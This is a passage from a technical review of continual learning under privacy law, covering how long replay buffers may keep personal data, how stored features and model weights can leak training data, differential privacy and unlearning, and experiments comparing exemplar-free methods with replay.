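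Consent is the natural legal basis, because the volunteers deal with the company directly and can refuse without losing anything. The alternative is legitimate interest, for which the CNIL sets three conditions. The interest must be lawful and clearly defined, the processing must be necessary, and the effect on people's privacy must not be disproportionate. Better autofocus probably meets the first condition. To meet the second, the company would have to show that anonymised or artificial images would not work. Blurred faces would be useless for training, but the company could crop out the background and delete names, dates and locations.

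Suppose the company then sets a retention period of one year for the full dataset and two more years for the buffer, with a review every six months. After the first year, it must delete the 48,000 photographs outside the buffer. At each review, it must ask whether the detector still needs the buffer and whether a smaller one would be enough.

Replay algorithms do not enforce such deadlines. If 50,000 photographs arrive every year and reservoir sampling fills the 2,000-photograph buffer, about 400 of the photographs in it at the end of the fifth year will be from the first year. iCaRL can keep the first exemplars on each list indefinitely. The company therefore has to give each photograph an expiry date and delete it on that date, even if the selection rule would keep it.

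Deleting expired photographs can cause the model to start forgetting again. The company can avoid this by asking new volunteers for photographs of their bare faces, since people without masks are easy to find. A company whose old data came from a discontinued product or a rare event may be unable to replace it.

Finally, if a volunteer withdraws her consent, the company has to find out whether the buffer contains any of her five photographs. If the company chose the 2,000 photographs at random, each of hers had a 4% chance of selection, so the chance that none was selected is about $0.96^5$, or 82%. The buffer therefore includes photographs of roughly 1,850 of the 10,000 volunteers.

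This is easy if the company kept an index of volunteers. If it deleted their names to protect them, Article 11 doesn't oblige it to keep identifying details just to answer requests. It must tell her, if possible, that it can't identify her. She can then send a copy of a photograph, and the company could look for a matching file. Running face recognition on everyone in the buffer to find one person would be harder to defend, since the CNIL warns that the need to answer requests can't justify overly intrusive methods.

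The company then deletes her photographs, along with any stored features or logits. It also tells anyone it gave copies to, unless telling them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It has one month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex or it has received many requests. The company can't refill the empty slots from the original dataset, but losing at most five of 2,000 photographs should barely affect the detector.

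Her withdrawal doesn't make the earlier training unlawful. If the detector contains no personal data, the company has nothing more to do. If it does contain personal data, her rights extend to the model, and the CNIL expects a company that still has its training data to consider retraining, unless the burden would be disproportionate. The company may combine several requests into one retraining run. This company has deleted most of its old photographs, so a detector retrained from scratch would probably be worse. The CNIL accepts that cost or technical impossibility can sometimes justify a refusal.

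The CNIL, France's data protection authority, recommends leaving a reasonable time between assembling a dataset and training on it, so that people can exercise their rights before their data influences the model.

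## Privacy attacks and formal guarantees

A company that has to delete its old photographs may want to keep something computed from them, such as feature vectors, a few synthetic images or just the trained model. Whether deleting the photographs protects the people in them depends on how much someone could recover from what the company keeps.

### Stored features

Latent replay and REMIND store a network's features instead of the images. In 2016, Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox trained networks to turn an image classifier's features back into pictures. Features from early layers gave detailed reconstructions. The networks could recover an image's colours and rough contours even from the last layers and from the predicted class probabilities.

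Stored feature vectors can reveal the data they were computed from. In 2018, Guangcan Mai and colleagues reconstructed faces from the feature vectors that a face recognition system stores, and the system matched most of the reconstructions to the original photographs. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly from their embeddings (the feature vectors of texts), and recovered full names from embeddings of clinical notes.

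A buffer of features probably has the same weakness, although none of these studies attacked a replay buffer. A learner has to keep the network that processes the features, so anyone who steals the buffer may well get the network too. Storing features from an earlier layer lets more of the network keep learning, but it also preserves more of the picture. Compression removes some detail, but REMIND still stores 1,568 bytes per photograph, about half the size of an uncompressed CIFAR-100 image, and people can recognise what CIFAR-100 images show.

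### Condensed exemplars

In 2022, Tian Dong, Bo Zhao and Lingjuan Lyu argued that dataset condensation gives privacy "for free", in a paper that won an award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They reported that an attacker could hardly tell whose data had gone into the condensed images, and argued theoretically that removing one original example would barely change the result.

Nicholas Carlini, Vitaly Feldman and Milad Nasr published a rebuttal the same year. They found major flaws in the experiments and the theory, and concluded that the paper gave no statistically significant evidence that condensation protects privacy better than a naive baseline. They also pointed to earlier results in which the standard method of private training was more accurate and had a provably lower rate of successful attacks.

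A low average success rate for attackers is weak evidence of privacy. Suppose an attack identifies one person in 1,000 with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. Its average accuracy is 50.05%, barely better than chance, but that one person has no protection.

Tianhang Zheng and Baochun Li later also disputed two assumptions behind the 2022 theory. They proposed condensation methods that add noise to obtain a formal privacy guarantee but lose some accuracy. The claim that condensation alone protects privacy now has little support, although a condensed image may still reveal less than an original.

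ProtoCore, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as privacy-preserving, uses synthetic images and stored averages that each represent a whole class. How much privacy this gives depends on what the classes are. If they are kinds of animal, the average blends many photographs. In a face recognition system, each class is one person, so the image and the average would both represent that person's face.

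### Trained weights

Deleting every stored example and keeping only the model doesn't remove the privacy risk. In 2022, Niv Haim and colleagues recovered recognisable training images from the weights of small networks trained to sort only about 500 images into two groups. In 2023, Gon Buzaglo and colleagues extended the result to networks with more classes and to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. They found that weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, made more of the images recoverable. In 2024, researchers recovered training images from classifiers trained on top of large pretrained networks, a common setup in recent continual learning.

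These results come from models trained on small datasets, and they don't show that an attacker could recover most of a training set of a million photographs. But a replay buffer is also small, and the network trains on it many times, so the findings may be more relevant to replay than to ordinary training.

A generator that replaces the buffer can also leak its training data. In a study published in 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted more than 600 memorised passages from the language model GPT-2, some containing names, phone numbers and email addresses.

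### Does replay make people easier to identify?

In membership inference, the attacker seeks less than in reconstruction. They already have a person's record and want to know whether the model trained on it. The answer can itself be sensitive, for example if everyone in the training data had the same disease. According to the survey *Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020), several studies attribute the attack's success to overfitting and memorisation. The attacker doesn't always need the model's confidence scores, and one attack used only a few queries to detect whether a model had trained on a particular user's texts.

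The memorisation score that Kozal and colleagues used is related to how easily an attacker can infer membership. In the earlier example, a network classified a strange photograph correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 20% of the time otherwise. An attacker who starts with even odds that the photograph was in the training data and sees a correct answer can raise that estimate to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or 83%.

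There seems to be no published experiment that directly tests whether repeated replay of the same few examples makes membership inference easier. Such a test would compare attacks on stored examples with attacks on similar examples that the model saw only once. The indirect evidence suggests that replay does raise the risk:

- In Chaudhry and colleagues' experiment, the model went through its full buffer about 29 times per task. An example that stayed there for nine more tasks would come up about 260 times, compared with once for an ordinary image.
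- Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that language models generated a passage that appeared ten times in their training data about 1,000 times as often, on average, as one that appeared once.
- Matthew Jagielski and colleagues found in 2022 that attacks on examples from early in training became less successful as training went on. Forgetting gives those people some protection, and replay would take it away from anyone in the buffer.

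Replay may therefore lower the privacy risk for the many people whose examples the learner discards and raise it for the few whose examples it keeps. The selection rule probably matters too. Typical examples have low memorisation scores, so keeping them should be safer than keeping unusual ones, which gradient-based selection tends to favour.

Developers often test a model's privacy by attacking it. Passing such a test shows only that those attacks failed. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) notes that many defences without a formal proof were later found vulnerable to more advanced attacks.

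### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a guarantee that holds against every attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by one record. A randomised algorithm $\mathcal A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any such pair and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[\mathcal A(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

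$\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any output. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0, every output is equally likely with or without the record, so the output reveals nothing about it. The table shows the most that an attacker who starts with even odds could learn about whether a record was in the data, ignoring $\delta$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Largest change in a probability | Attacker's certainty, at most |
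|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73.1% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |

At $\varepsilon=8$, differential privacy formally guarantees almost nothing, but real attacks usually achieve far less than the guarantee allows. Borja Balle and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker who knew every training example except one could reconstruct the missing one from a model trained without differential privacy. Differential privacy could prevent this at settings that reduce accuracy only slightly.

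The term $\delta$ allows for rare failures. An algorithm that published each record in full with probability 1 in 10,000 would satisfy the definition with $\delta=10^{-4}$. In a dataset of a million people, it would expose about 100, so $\delta$ should be much smaller than one divided by the number of records.

The definition also limits memorisation. If a model with $\varepsilon=1$ gets the strange photograph wrong 5% of the time after training on it, the model would get it wrong at most $2.72\times5\%$, or 13.6%, of the time without training on it. The model can therefore do well on the photograph only if it would have done nearly as well without it. This protects unusual people but makes rare cases hard to learn.

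The standard training method, DP-SGD, limits each example's gradient to a fixed maximum length, sums the gradients in a batch and adds random noise to the sum. Anything computed from the result without going back to the data has the same privacy guarantee. However, the guarantee normally covers one record and is weaker for people with several. The volunteer with five photographs in the training data would have a guarantee of $5\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$.

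### Replay from a private generator

Farquhar and Gal (2019), in *Differentially Private Continual Learning*, considered hospitals that may be unable to keep patient data permanently. For each class in each new dataset, their method trains a GAN, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. It trains these networks with clipped gradients and noise, then deletes the data and keeps the generator. The main model can replay any number of generated examples without further privacy loss. Each dataset has its own generators, so the loss doesn't build up as tasks accumulate.

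Farquhar and Gal tested the method on class-incremental Split MNIST. Two versions treated 1% of the images as public, leaving them unprotected, and set $\varepsilon$ to 1 or 2 for each class's generator. Both did better than using the public images alone. Without public data, the method did much worse than its non-private version, even with $\varepsilon=5$ and $\delta=10^{-4}$, limits that Farquhar and Gal call excessively generous.

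Treating 1% of the data as public is a bigger concession than it sounds, because it comes to about 600 real images, or 60 per digit, and van de Ven and colleagues reached 88.8% on a similar test by storing 100 per digit. A hospital also can't simply make 1% of its patients' records public. The experiment shows that the approach can work for very simple images if similar public data exists.

### Private models with unprotected buffers

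Several later methods went back to storing real examples. They train the model with differential privacy, which gives its weights a privacy guarantee but does not protect the buffer. Tobaben, Alrawajfeh and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Leakage via Output Label Space and Differentially Private Continual Learning*, list three such methods from 2021 and 2022. The guarantee holds as long as nobody outside sees the buffer. A thief or an employee who opened it would find the original records, and Tobaben and colleagues warn that keeping those records for long could also violate the GDPR's storage limits.

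Replay also makes it harder to guarantee the privacy of the weights. Lai, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Lifelong DP* that a learner reads its buffer at every training step, and that an attacker may see a new version of the model after each task. Suppose each task uses a privacy budget of $\varepsilon=0.5$ for the new data and another 0.5 for the buffer. An earlier method by Pradnya Desai and colleagues would give a total of 1, because each person's data belongs to only one task. But an example stored in the first of ten tasks stays in use during the other nine, and those nine uses alone add up to 4.5. Adding the budgets of all ten tasks gives a safe upper limit of 10. More careful accounting lowers the total, but it still grows with the number of tasks.

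Lai and colleagues propose adding noise to the inputs and hidden layers once and reusing the noisy data, so that reading it again doesn't increase the privacy loss. Their result concerns the formal limit on that loss and doesn't measure how well an attack works. Tobaben and colleagues still class the method's buffer as unprotected.

*Forget What's Sensitive, Remember What Matters* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adds different amounts of noise to different tokens in a text. Each token gets a sensitivity score between 0 and 1, which is higher if the model assigns the token a low probability or if the token is common in only a few tasks. The token's $\varepsilon$ falls from 10 at a score of 0 to 1 at a score of 1, and is 3.25 at a score of 0.5. After six tasks, the method's average performance score was 0.573, compared with 0.434 for replay with DP-SGD.

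The two guarantees protect different things, so this comparison is less favourable than it looks. If every token in a 20-token sentence has $\varepsilon=5$, simple addition gives $\varepsilon=100$ for the sentence. Surprising words are also not always the private ones. For example, "diabetes" may be common across tasks and still be the most sensitive word in a patient's record.

### When the class names leak

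A classifier's list of possible labels can reveal whether someone's record was in the training data, even if its weights are perfectly private. Tobaben and colleagues give the example of a classifier that can answer only "Healthy" or "Type 1". After one new patient joins the dataset, the next version can also answer "Type 2". An attacker who knows that this patient is the only possible addition can tell with certainty whether the patient's record was included. No value of $\varepsilon$ bounds this leak, because the new label has probability 0 without the patient, and 0 multiplied by any number is still 0.

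The problem affects any classifier, but continual learning makes it worse because new classes keep arriving. Tobaben and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to use a public list of labels that doesn't depend on the data, such as an international classification of diseases. The learner maps any label outside the list to a broader category or drops the example. In their tests, a list with 1,000 times as many labels as necessary usually reduced accuracy only slightly.

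The other remedy uses part of the privacy budget to publish labels. It adds random noise to the number of examples in each class and publishes the class's label only if the noisy count exceeds a threshold. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the threshold is 11 and the noise is a whole number from −11 to 11. A label with one example has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being published, and a label with 23 or more is always published. This protects the only patient with a rare disease, but the model can't learn to recognise that disease.

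### Accuracy without an unprotected buffer

Tobaben and colleagues also keep no unprotected data between tasks. Both of their methods start from a large image network pretrained on public photographs. The first, a cosine classifier, never changes the network. It scales each image's feature vector to length one, sums the vectors in each class, adds noise to each sum and keeps only the noisy sums. It assigns a new image to the class whose noisy sum is closest in direction to the image's feature vector. The second method trains a small set of extra weights for each task with DP-SGD and combines the resulting models into an ensemble.

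They tested both in class-incremental form on ten-task versions of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 drawings, cartoons and other renditions in 200 classes. The figures are final average accuracies in percent, with $\delta=10^{-5}$.

| Method | CIFAR-100, $\varepsilon=1$ | CIFAR-100, $\varepsilon=8$ | CIFAR-100, no privacy | ImageNet-R, $\varepsilon=1$ | ImageNet-R, $\varepsilon=8$ | ImageNet-R, no privacy |
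|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 9.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 1.5 | 23.5 | 9.1 |
| Cosine classifier | 72.8 | 78.9 | 79.0 | 13.0 | 46.2 | 56.3 |
| Ensemble | 79.8 | 85.3 | 79.4 | 33.2 | 64.9 | 74.3 |
| All data at once | 86.1 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 56.6 | 73.8 | 78.2 |

With strong privacy, the cosine classifier loses about 6 points on CIFAR-100 and 43 on ImageNet-R. The ensemble's odd result on CIFAR-100 without privacy comes from runs that varied widely, apparently because the separate models were overconfident about classes missing from their training data. At both values of $\varepsilon$, both methods also beat an improved version of Desai and colleagues' method, which had a buffer of real images.

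The number of examples per class helps explain the difference. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, while ImageNet-R has between 41 and 334. At $\varepsilon=1$, the noise that the cosine classifier adds to a class's 768-dimensional sum has a length of about 100, regardless of how many images the class has. In these runs, every class gets new noise at each of the ten tasks, which brings the total length to about 330. The sum's length is at most the number of images in the class, so it can exceed the noise on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet-R the noise is longer for practically every class.

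A private summary of past data can therefore work well when it covers many records and fail when it covers few. Splitting the same data into smaller parts has a similar effect. When Tobaben and colleagues spread half of CIFAR-100's classes evenly over all ten tasks and published labels privately, the cosine classifier's accuracy was only 44% at $\varepsilon=1$, but 79% at $\varepsilon=8$.

Without noise, a summary of very few records may not protect anyone's privacy. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (Störk, 2026) describes a method that replaces the buffer of stored examples with a summary of the directions in feature space that each task uses. The method computes these directions from the matrix $\Sigma=\mathbb E[\varphi\varphi^\top]$, where $\varphi$ is an example's feature vector. If a task has only one example, $\Sigma$ is $\varphi\varphi^\top$, which reveals the feature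 vector except for its sign.

Tobaben and colleagues' guarantees depend on the generous assumptions that the pretraining photographs are public and that each record appears in only one task. The guarantees also don't count the privacy lost by using the data to tune settings such as the learning rate. This omission is common in the field, but it means that the true $\varepsilon$ is somewhat higher than reported.

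### Privacy noise and forgetting

Differential privacy can also make forgetting worse. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-Plastic Subspace Construction for Differentially Private Continual LoRA*, trained a pretrained image network on 20 tasks from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers often misclassify. With differential privacy at $\varepsilon=3$, the network learned new tasks about as well as it did without privacy. But after all 20 tasks, its accuracy on the first five had fallen to 44.2%, compared with 51.2% without privacy. Most of this gap came from training on the later tasks.

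Part of the trouble comes from LoRA, which represents a change to the network as the product of two small matrices, $B$ and $A$. If both receive noise, $\xi_B$ and $\xi_A$, the error in the product is

$$(B+\xi_B)(A+\xi_A)-BA=B\xi_A+\xi_BA+\xi_B\xi_A$$

Keeping $A$ fixed during each task leaves only the middle term. Liu and colleagues choose the fixed $A$ partly from directions that earlier private updates used and partly from the pretrained weights. Neither requires using the private data again, so the choice causes no further privacy loss. They also scale down new changes along directions that earlier tasks used heavily.

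The table gives final accuracy in percent on ImageNet-R, split into 20 tasks.

| Method | $\varepsilon=1$ | $\varepsilon=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on both matrices | 3.3 | 45.8 |
| Fixed $A$ | 34.5 | 64.5 |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 48.7 | 68.1 |

Fixing $A$ accounts for most of the gain. With ten tasks and $\varepsilon=3$, their method scored 71.9%, more than Tobaben and colleagues' ensemble scored under the much weaker privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon=8$, although the two papers' training details differ. It also stores no examples. The choice of method can thus recover much of the accuracy lost to privacy protection, at least when training can start from a strong public model.

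### Hiding whether someone took part

A service that keeps learning may publish a new model after every batch of data, and a user may want to hide that they contributed at all. Standard privacy proofs compare two streams that differ in one position, but removing one person's data moves everything after it up by one, which changes every later batch. With batches of three, the stream A, B, C, D, E, F, G starts with the batches ABC and DEF. Without B, it starts with ACD and EFG.

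In *Continual Learning With Participation Privacy*, Chan, Shi and colleagues (2026) solve this by holding data back and releasing it in batches of random size, between $U$ and $2U$ records. They prove that one person's absence then affects at most two neighbouring batches, so ordinary private training methods can provide the remaining protection. The guarantee covers every published model and the times of publication, even if the models influence what data arrives next. The method introduces a delay because $U$ grows in proportion to $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$, so halving the $\varepsilon$ for this step doubles the minimum batch size.

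### Removing an example's influence

Deleting a person's example from the buffer after an erasure request stops the model from training on it again, but doesn't undo earlier training. In the two-weight model, training on task A and then on task B leaves the weights at (0, 1), even if the learner deletes A's example in between. If the model had trained only on B, its weights would have stayed at (0, 0), which already fits B. The second weight is 1 because of A, and no amount of training on B will change it.

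Methods that prevent forgetting tend to preserve this influence. For a model that trains one linear layer on fixed features, Störk shows that a change $\Delta$ in the weights raises the loss on a fully learned task A by exactly

$$\frac12\,\Delta^\top\Sigma_A\,\Delta$$

where $\Sigma_A$ is task A's version of the matrix $\Sigma$. A learner can keep this at zero by changing only weights or combinations of weights that A's examples don't use. But then its outputs on all of A's examples stay the same, including those that someone has asked it to forget.

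Traces can also remain in the rest of the buffer. In the earlier herding example, with values 0, 1, 2 and 9, the mean is 3 and the first exemplar is 2. Without the 9, both would be 1. A one-slot buffer that holds the 2 therefore still reflects the data of the person who contributed the 9, although it never stored that value. The learner can easily correct the mean to $(4\times3-9)/3=1$, but it needs the 9 to do so, and the person may have to supply it again.

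Neural networks offer no simple way to subtract an example's influence, and retraining without the example requires the other data. SISA, which Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed, divides the data among several models so that deleting an example requires retraining only one of them. The company still has to keep that model's training data, which a small buffer is meant to make unnecessary.

Even retraining may not remove all information about deleted records if people decide what to delete after seeing the published model. Rishav Chourasia and Neil Shah showed in 2023 that the remaining data can then carry information about those records. They also showed that deletion methods that save intermediate results for speed can leak deleted information over a series of releases.

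A few methods combine continual learning with exact unlearning, which leaves the model as if it had never seen the deleted data. In 2022, Bo Liu, Qiang Liu and Peter Stone proposed training a separate network for any task the user may later want to withdraw, so that deleting the network removes the task completely. PALL, which Ozan Özdenizci and colleagues presented in 2025, gives each task its own sparse part of one network but lets tasks share weights. It can remove a task exactly, and it uses a buffer of stored examples to keep the removal from harming the remaining tasks.

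Both methods remove whole tasks, but an erasure request usually concerns one person's records, such as five photographs out of 50,000. To honour it exactly, these methods would have to remove the entire task containing the photographs and relearn that task from everyone else's data, which the company may already have deleted.

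## Experiments on learning without stored data

Exemplar-free methods keep no examples from earlier data. They try to prevent forgetting by using what remains after an organisation deletes that data, such as the trained network, its outputs or a few statistics for each class. The accuracy lost by not keeping examples depends largely on whether the network starts from random weights or good pretrained ones.

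### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. The loss on a new task becomes

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ after the earlier tasks, and $F_i$ is that weight's importance. EWC measures importance with the Fisher information, which is large if a small change in the weight would change the model's predictions a lot.

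In the two-weight model, training on task A ends at (1, 1), and both weights have an importance of 1. With $\lambda=1$ and half the squared error as the loss, training on task B then ends at (0.5, 1). The model outputs 1.5 on A instead of 2, and 0.5 on B instead of 0. A larger $\lambda$ would reduce the error on A but increase it on B. No value of $\lambda$ leads to (0, 2), which solves both tasks.

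EWC misses this solution because it treats each weight separately. Lowering $w_1$ does not harm performance on A if $w_2$ rises by the same amount. A full matrix of importances, with an entry for every pair of weights, would account for this trade-off. The penalty would then be proportional to $(w_1+w_2-2)^2$, and training on B would reach (0, 2). But for a ResNet-18, with 11.7 million weights, that matrix would have about 137 trillion entries.

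### Matching the old model's outputs

Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem introduced in 2016, protects the model's outputs instead of its weights. It runs the old model on the new images and trains the new model to give similar answers for the old classes:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\text{new data}}\big[D\big(f_{\text{old}}(x),f_\theta(x)\big)\big]$$

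where $D$ measures the difference between the two sets of outputs. Dark experience replay applies the same idea to stored old examples. LwF has only the new ones, so a photograph of a lorry can tell it what "cat" score the old model gives to lorries, but not what score it gives to cats.

LwF should therefore work best when new images resemble old ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LibContinual*, tested it on a sequence of five small datasets of everyday photographs, clothes, letters and two kinds of digits. LwF ended at 39.8% accuracy, while iCaRL, which stores images, reached 81.2%. When they shuffled the classes so that each task mixed several datasets, LwF rose to 54.9% and iCaRL barely changed. This fits the explanation, since shuffling probably gave each new task some images similar to old ones.

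### Why class-incremental learning suffers most

Class-incremental training without replay offers no comparison that would fix the boundary between old and new classes. It also pushes the model in a harmful direction. A classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities $p_k$. If the correct class is $y$, the derivative of the usual loss is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k}=\begin{cases}p_k-1 & \text{if } k=y\\ p_k & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

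Every old class is a wrong answer for every new example, so the derivative of the loss with respect to its score is always positive. Training on each new example therefore lowers the old classes' scores, and without replay no example raises them. Eventually the model assigns new classes even to images it once classified correctly, such as a photograph of a cat.

A penalty on weight changes can slow this process, but it gives the model no information about where the boundary should be. When Li and colleagues ran EWC on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, its final accuracy was 11.0%. A model that got the ten newest classes right and everything else wrong would score 10%.

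If a model is told which task an input belongs to, it can ignore the scores of classes from other tasks. Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, tested methods with and without this information on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks. EWC scored 50.6% with it and 12.9% without it, while LwF scored 52.9% and 19.6%.

### Class means in a frozen network

Another approach is to stop training the network and store the average feature vector of each class:

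$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\varphi(x_i)$$

As in iCaRL, the classifier picks the class with the nearest mean. To update a mean, the learner needs only the old mean and the number of examples used to compute it.

Each mean depends only on examples of its own class, so learning "lorry" does not move the mean for "cat". The boundary between the two classes lies halfway between their means, even if the learner never trained on them together. Van de Ven and colleagues suspected that class-incremental learning needs some comparison between classes, and this method compares them when it classifies an example.

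Like the stored activations in latent replay, the means become outdated if the network keeps learning. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) describes a way to align old and new features. The method helped little with a pretrained network, because practitioners usually train such networks with a very low learning rate, so the features hardly change.

Class means also ignore how much a class varies. FeCAM, another exemplar-free method, stores a covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ for each class and measures distance as

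$$(\varphi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,(\varphi(x)-\mu_c)$$

so a difference counts for less in a direction in which the class varies widely.

### Closed-form classifiers

Analytic classifiers also use fixed features, but they solve for the output layer's weights directly instead of using gradient descent. They keep two running sums over all examples, where $y_i$ is the correct output for example $i$:

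$$G=\sum_i\varphi(x_i)\varphi(x_i)^\top,\qquad C=\sum_i\varphi(x_i)\,y_i^\top$$

The weights that minimise the squared error, with a small penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, are then

$$W=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}C$$

Because sums don't depend on the order of the examples, the output layer is exactly the one the learner would get from all the data at once, and it forgets nothing.

For the two-weight model, task A adds $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ to $G$ and $(2,2)$ to $C$. Task B adds $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ to $G$ and nothing to $C$. With a negligible $\lambda$, the weights must satisfy $2w_1+w_2=2$ and $w_1+w_2=2$, so the solution is $(0,2)$. The learner solves both tasks after deleting A's example. With so little data, however, someone could work out the example from the sums.

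The guarantee covers only the output layer. If the frozen features don't distinguish two classes, no choice of $W$ can separate them. In *CIFNet* (2025), two analytic methods had the highest average accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, but on CIFAR-100 they scored lower than a method that kept adapting a pretrained network.

### Generative replay

Early versions of generative replay trained a generator alongside the classifier. The generator could then forget too, and training it on its own earlier output let errors build up. Farquhar and Gal avoided this by training a separate generator for each dataset. Language models can generate their own replay text.

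*Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut* (2026) shows why using a large text-to-image model directly to generate old-class images goes wrong. Such a model can already generate images of many things, so it may need no further training, but the old-class images in training are then all synthetic, while the new-class images are all real. The classifier can therefore separate old from new by detecting whether an image is synthetic. At test time every image is real, so the classifier assigns most images of old classes to new ones. It still distinguishes well between classes within the same task.

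The paper's method, DREAM, works as follows:

1. While the real images of a class are available, a vision-language model describes their colours, poses, backgrounds and actions. The system stores these captions.
2. When new classes arrive, the image generator draws the old classes from their captions. It also draws the new classes, for which real photographs are available.
3. The system compares real and synthetic images of the new classes to find the directions in feature space that separate the two kinds.
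4. It shrinks all features along those directions and pulls synthetic features towards stored class averages from real images.

If the columns of $U$ are the directions found in the third step, the shrinking turns a centred feature vector $z$ into

$$\tilde z=(I-\gamma UU^\top)z$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, for example, the component of $z$ along each direction falls to a tenth of its size. DREAM doesn't remove these components completely because they may also contain information about the class.

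DREAM was more accurate on four image datasets than other methods that store no images, and about as accurate as methods that store them. But the generator must be able to generate images of the old classes, which is more likely for cats than for a rare skin lesion. A caption that describes a person's appearance and surroundings may still be personal data.

### The price when training from scratch

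Li and colleagues re-ran 19 methods with one code base. On CIFAR-100, they compared LwF with iCaRL, which stored 2,000 images, using a small network that started from random weights. They measured accuracy in percent, averaged over the stages.

| Number of tasks | LwF, no stored images | iCaRL, 2,000 stored images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56.4 | 66.8 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 44.9 | 63.7 | 18.8 |

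Both methods train the network to match its old outputs, so the stored images probably account for much of the difference. iCaRL also classifies by class means, which may have contributed. Both methods date from 2016, so the comparison doesn't measure the best either approach can do today.

Vahedifar and colleagues report no loss in accuracy from learning without stored data. Their method estimates how much each filter in the network contributes to accuracy by replacing filters' outputs with their average values in many random orders. It then freezes the most valuable filters for each task and leaves the rest free to learn. On ImageNet split into ten tasks, it reached 41.3% accuracy without stored images, compared with 40.2% for DyTox, a replay method that stored 20,000 images.

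This result needs some caution because another table in the same paper gives 39.4% for the new method, which would put it slightly behind DyTox. DyTox was also ahead on CIFAR-100, with 55.8% to 54.7%. Final accuracy is usually lower than the average over stages, but iCaRL's 21.5% on CIFAR-100 is still surprisingly low for a method that averaged 63.7% in Li and colleagues' run. The two leading methods seem about equal, but the other replay methods may not have been tested fairly.

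Results for the same method can vary a lot between papers. LwF averaged 30.7% on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks in *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut*, 14 points lower than in Li and colleagues' test. Comparisons with replay also depend on the size of the buffer. *PatchAdaNet* (2026) reports 65.9% on CIFAR-10 without stored images, compared with 57.8% for a replay method that stored only 100 images, or ten per class.

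Exemplar-free methods that freeze the network after the first task do better when that task is large, because the network can learn general features from it. *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (2025) includes tests on Tiny-ImageNet in which the network learned half of the 200 classes first. FeCAM, which freezes the network, had a final accuracy of 53.5% whether the remaining classes came in five tasks or ten. LwF, which keeps training it, scored 52.1% with five tasks and 42.0% with ten. Training on all the data at once gave about 66%, roughly 12 points more than FeCAM.

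### The price with a pretrained network

With a strong pretrained network, exemplar-free methods can beat replay. In *Rehearsal-free and Task-free Online Continual Learning With Contrastive Prompt*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave every method the same frozen vision transformer, an image network pretrained on the roughly 14 million labelled images of ImageNet-21K, and showed it each training image once. Some of the methods learn prompts, small sets of extra vectors that they feed into the network along with the image. The figures are final accuracies in percent.

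| Method | Stored images | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 200 | 53.6 | 44.9 |
| LwF | 0 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| L2P (prompts) | 0 | 29.8 | 22.9 |
| Class means | 0 | 66.8 | 45.4 |
| Class means with prompts | 0 | 71.2 | 46.8 |

Classifying by plain class means beat replay by 13 points on CIFAR-100, but the replay method stored only two images per class and trained an ordinary output layer, which tends to favour new classes. The two methods therefore differ in their classifiers as well as in whether they store images. On ImageNet-R, replay was only half a point behind.

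L2P scored low for a different reason. Wang and colleagues had removed the parts of it that use task labels during training, because their learner doesn't know when one task ends and the next begins. Li and colleagues got 79.1% from L2P on CIFAR-100, also in one pass. Some exemplar-free methods evidently depend on task labels, which a company with a continuous stream of data may not have.

When Li and colleagues allowed normal training, the best exemplar-free method on ten-task CIFAR-100 was RanPAC, an analytic classifier, with a final accuracy of 91.8%. Tobaben and colleagues got about the same accuracy, 90.7%, by training a pretrained network on all the data at once, though the training details differed.

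*Mind the Gap* (2025) tested an exemplar-free method based on CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with text. The method beat all competitors, including those that replay old data, by at least 1.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.8 on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-100, it did slightly worse than two replay methods. One of these, CLAP, became much less accurate without its replayed data, so old data can still help a method designed to use it.

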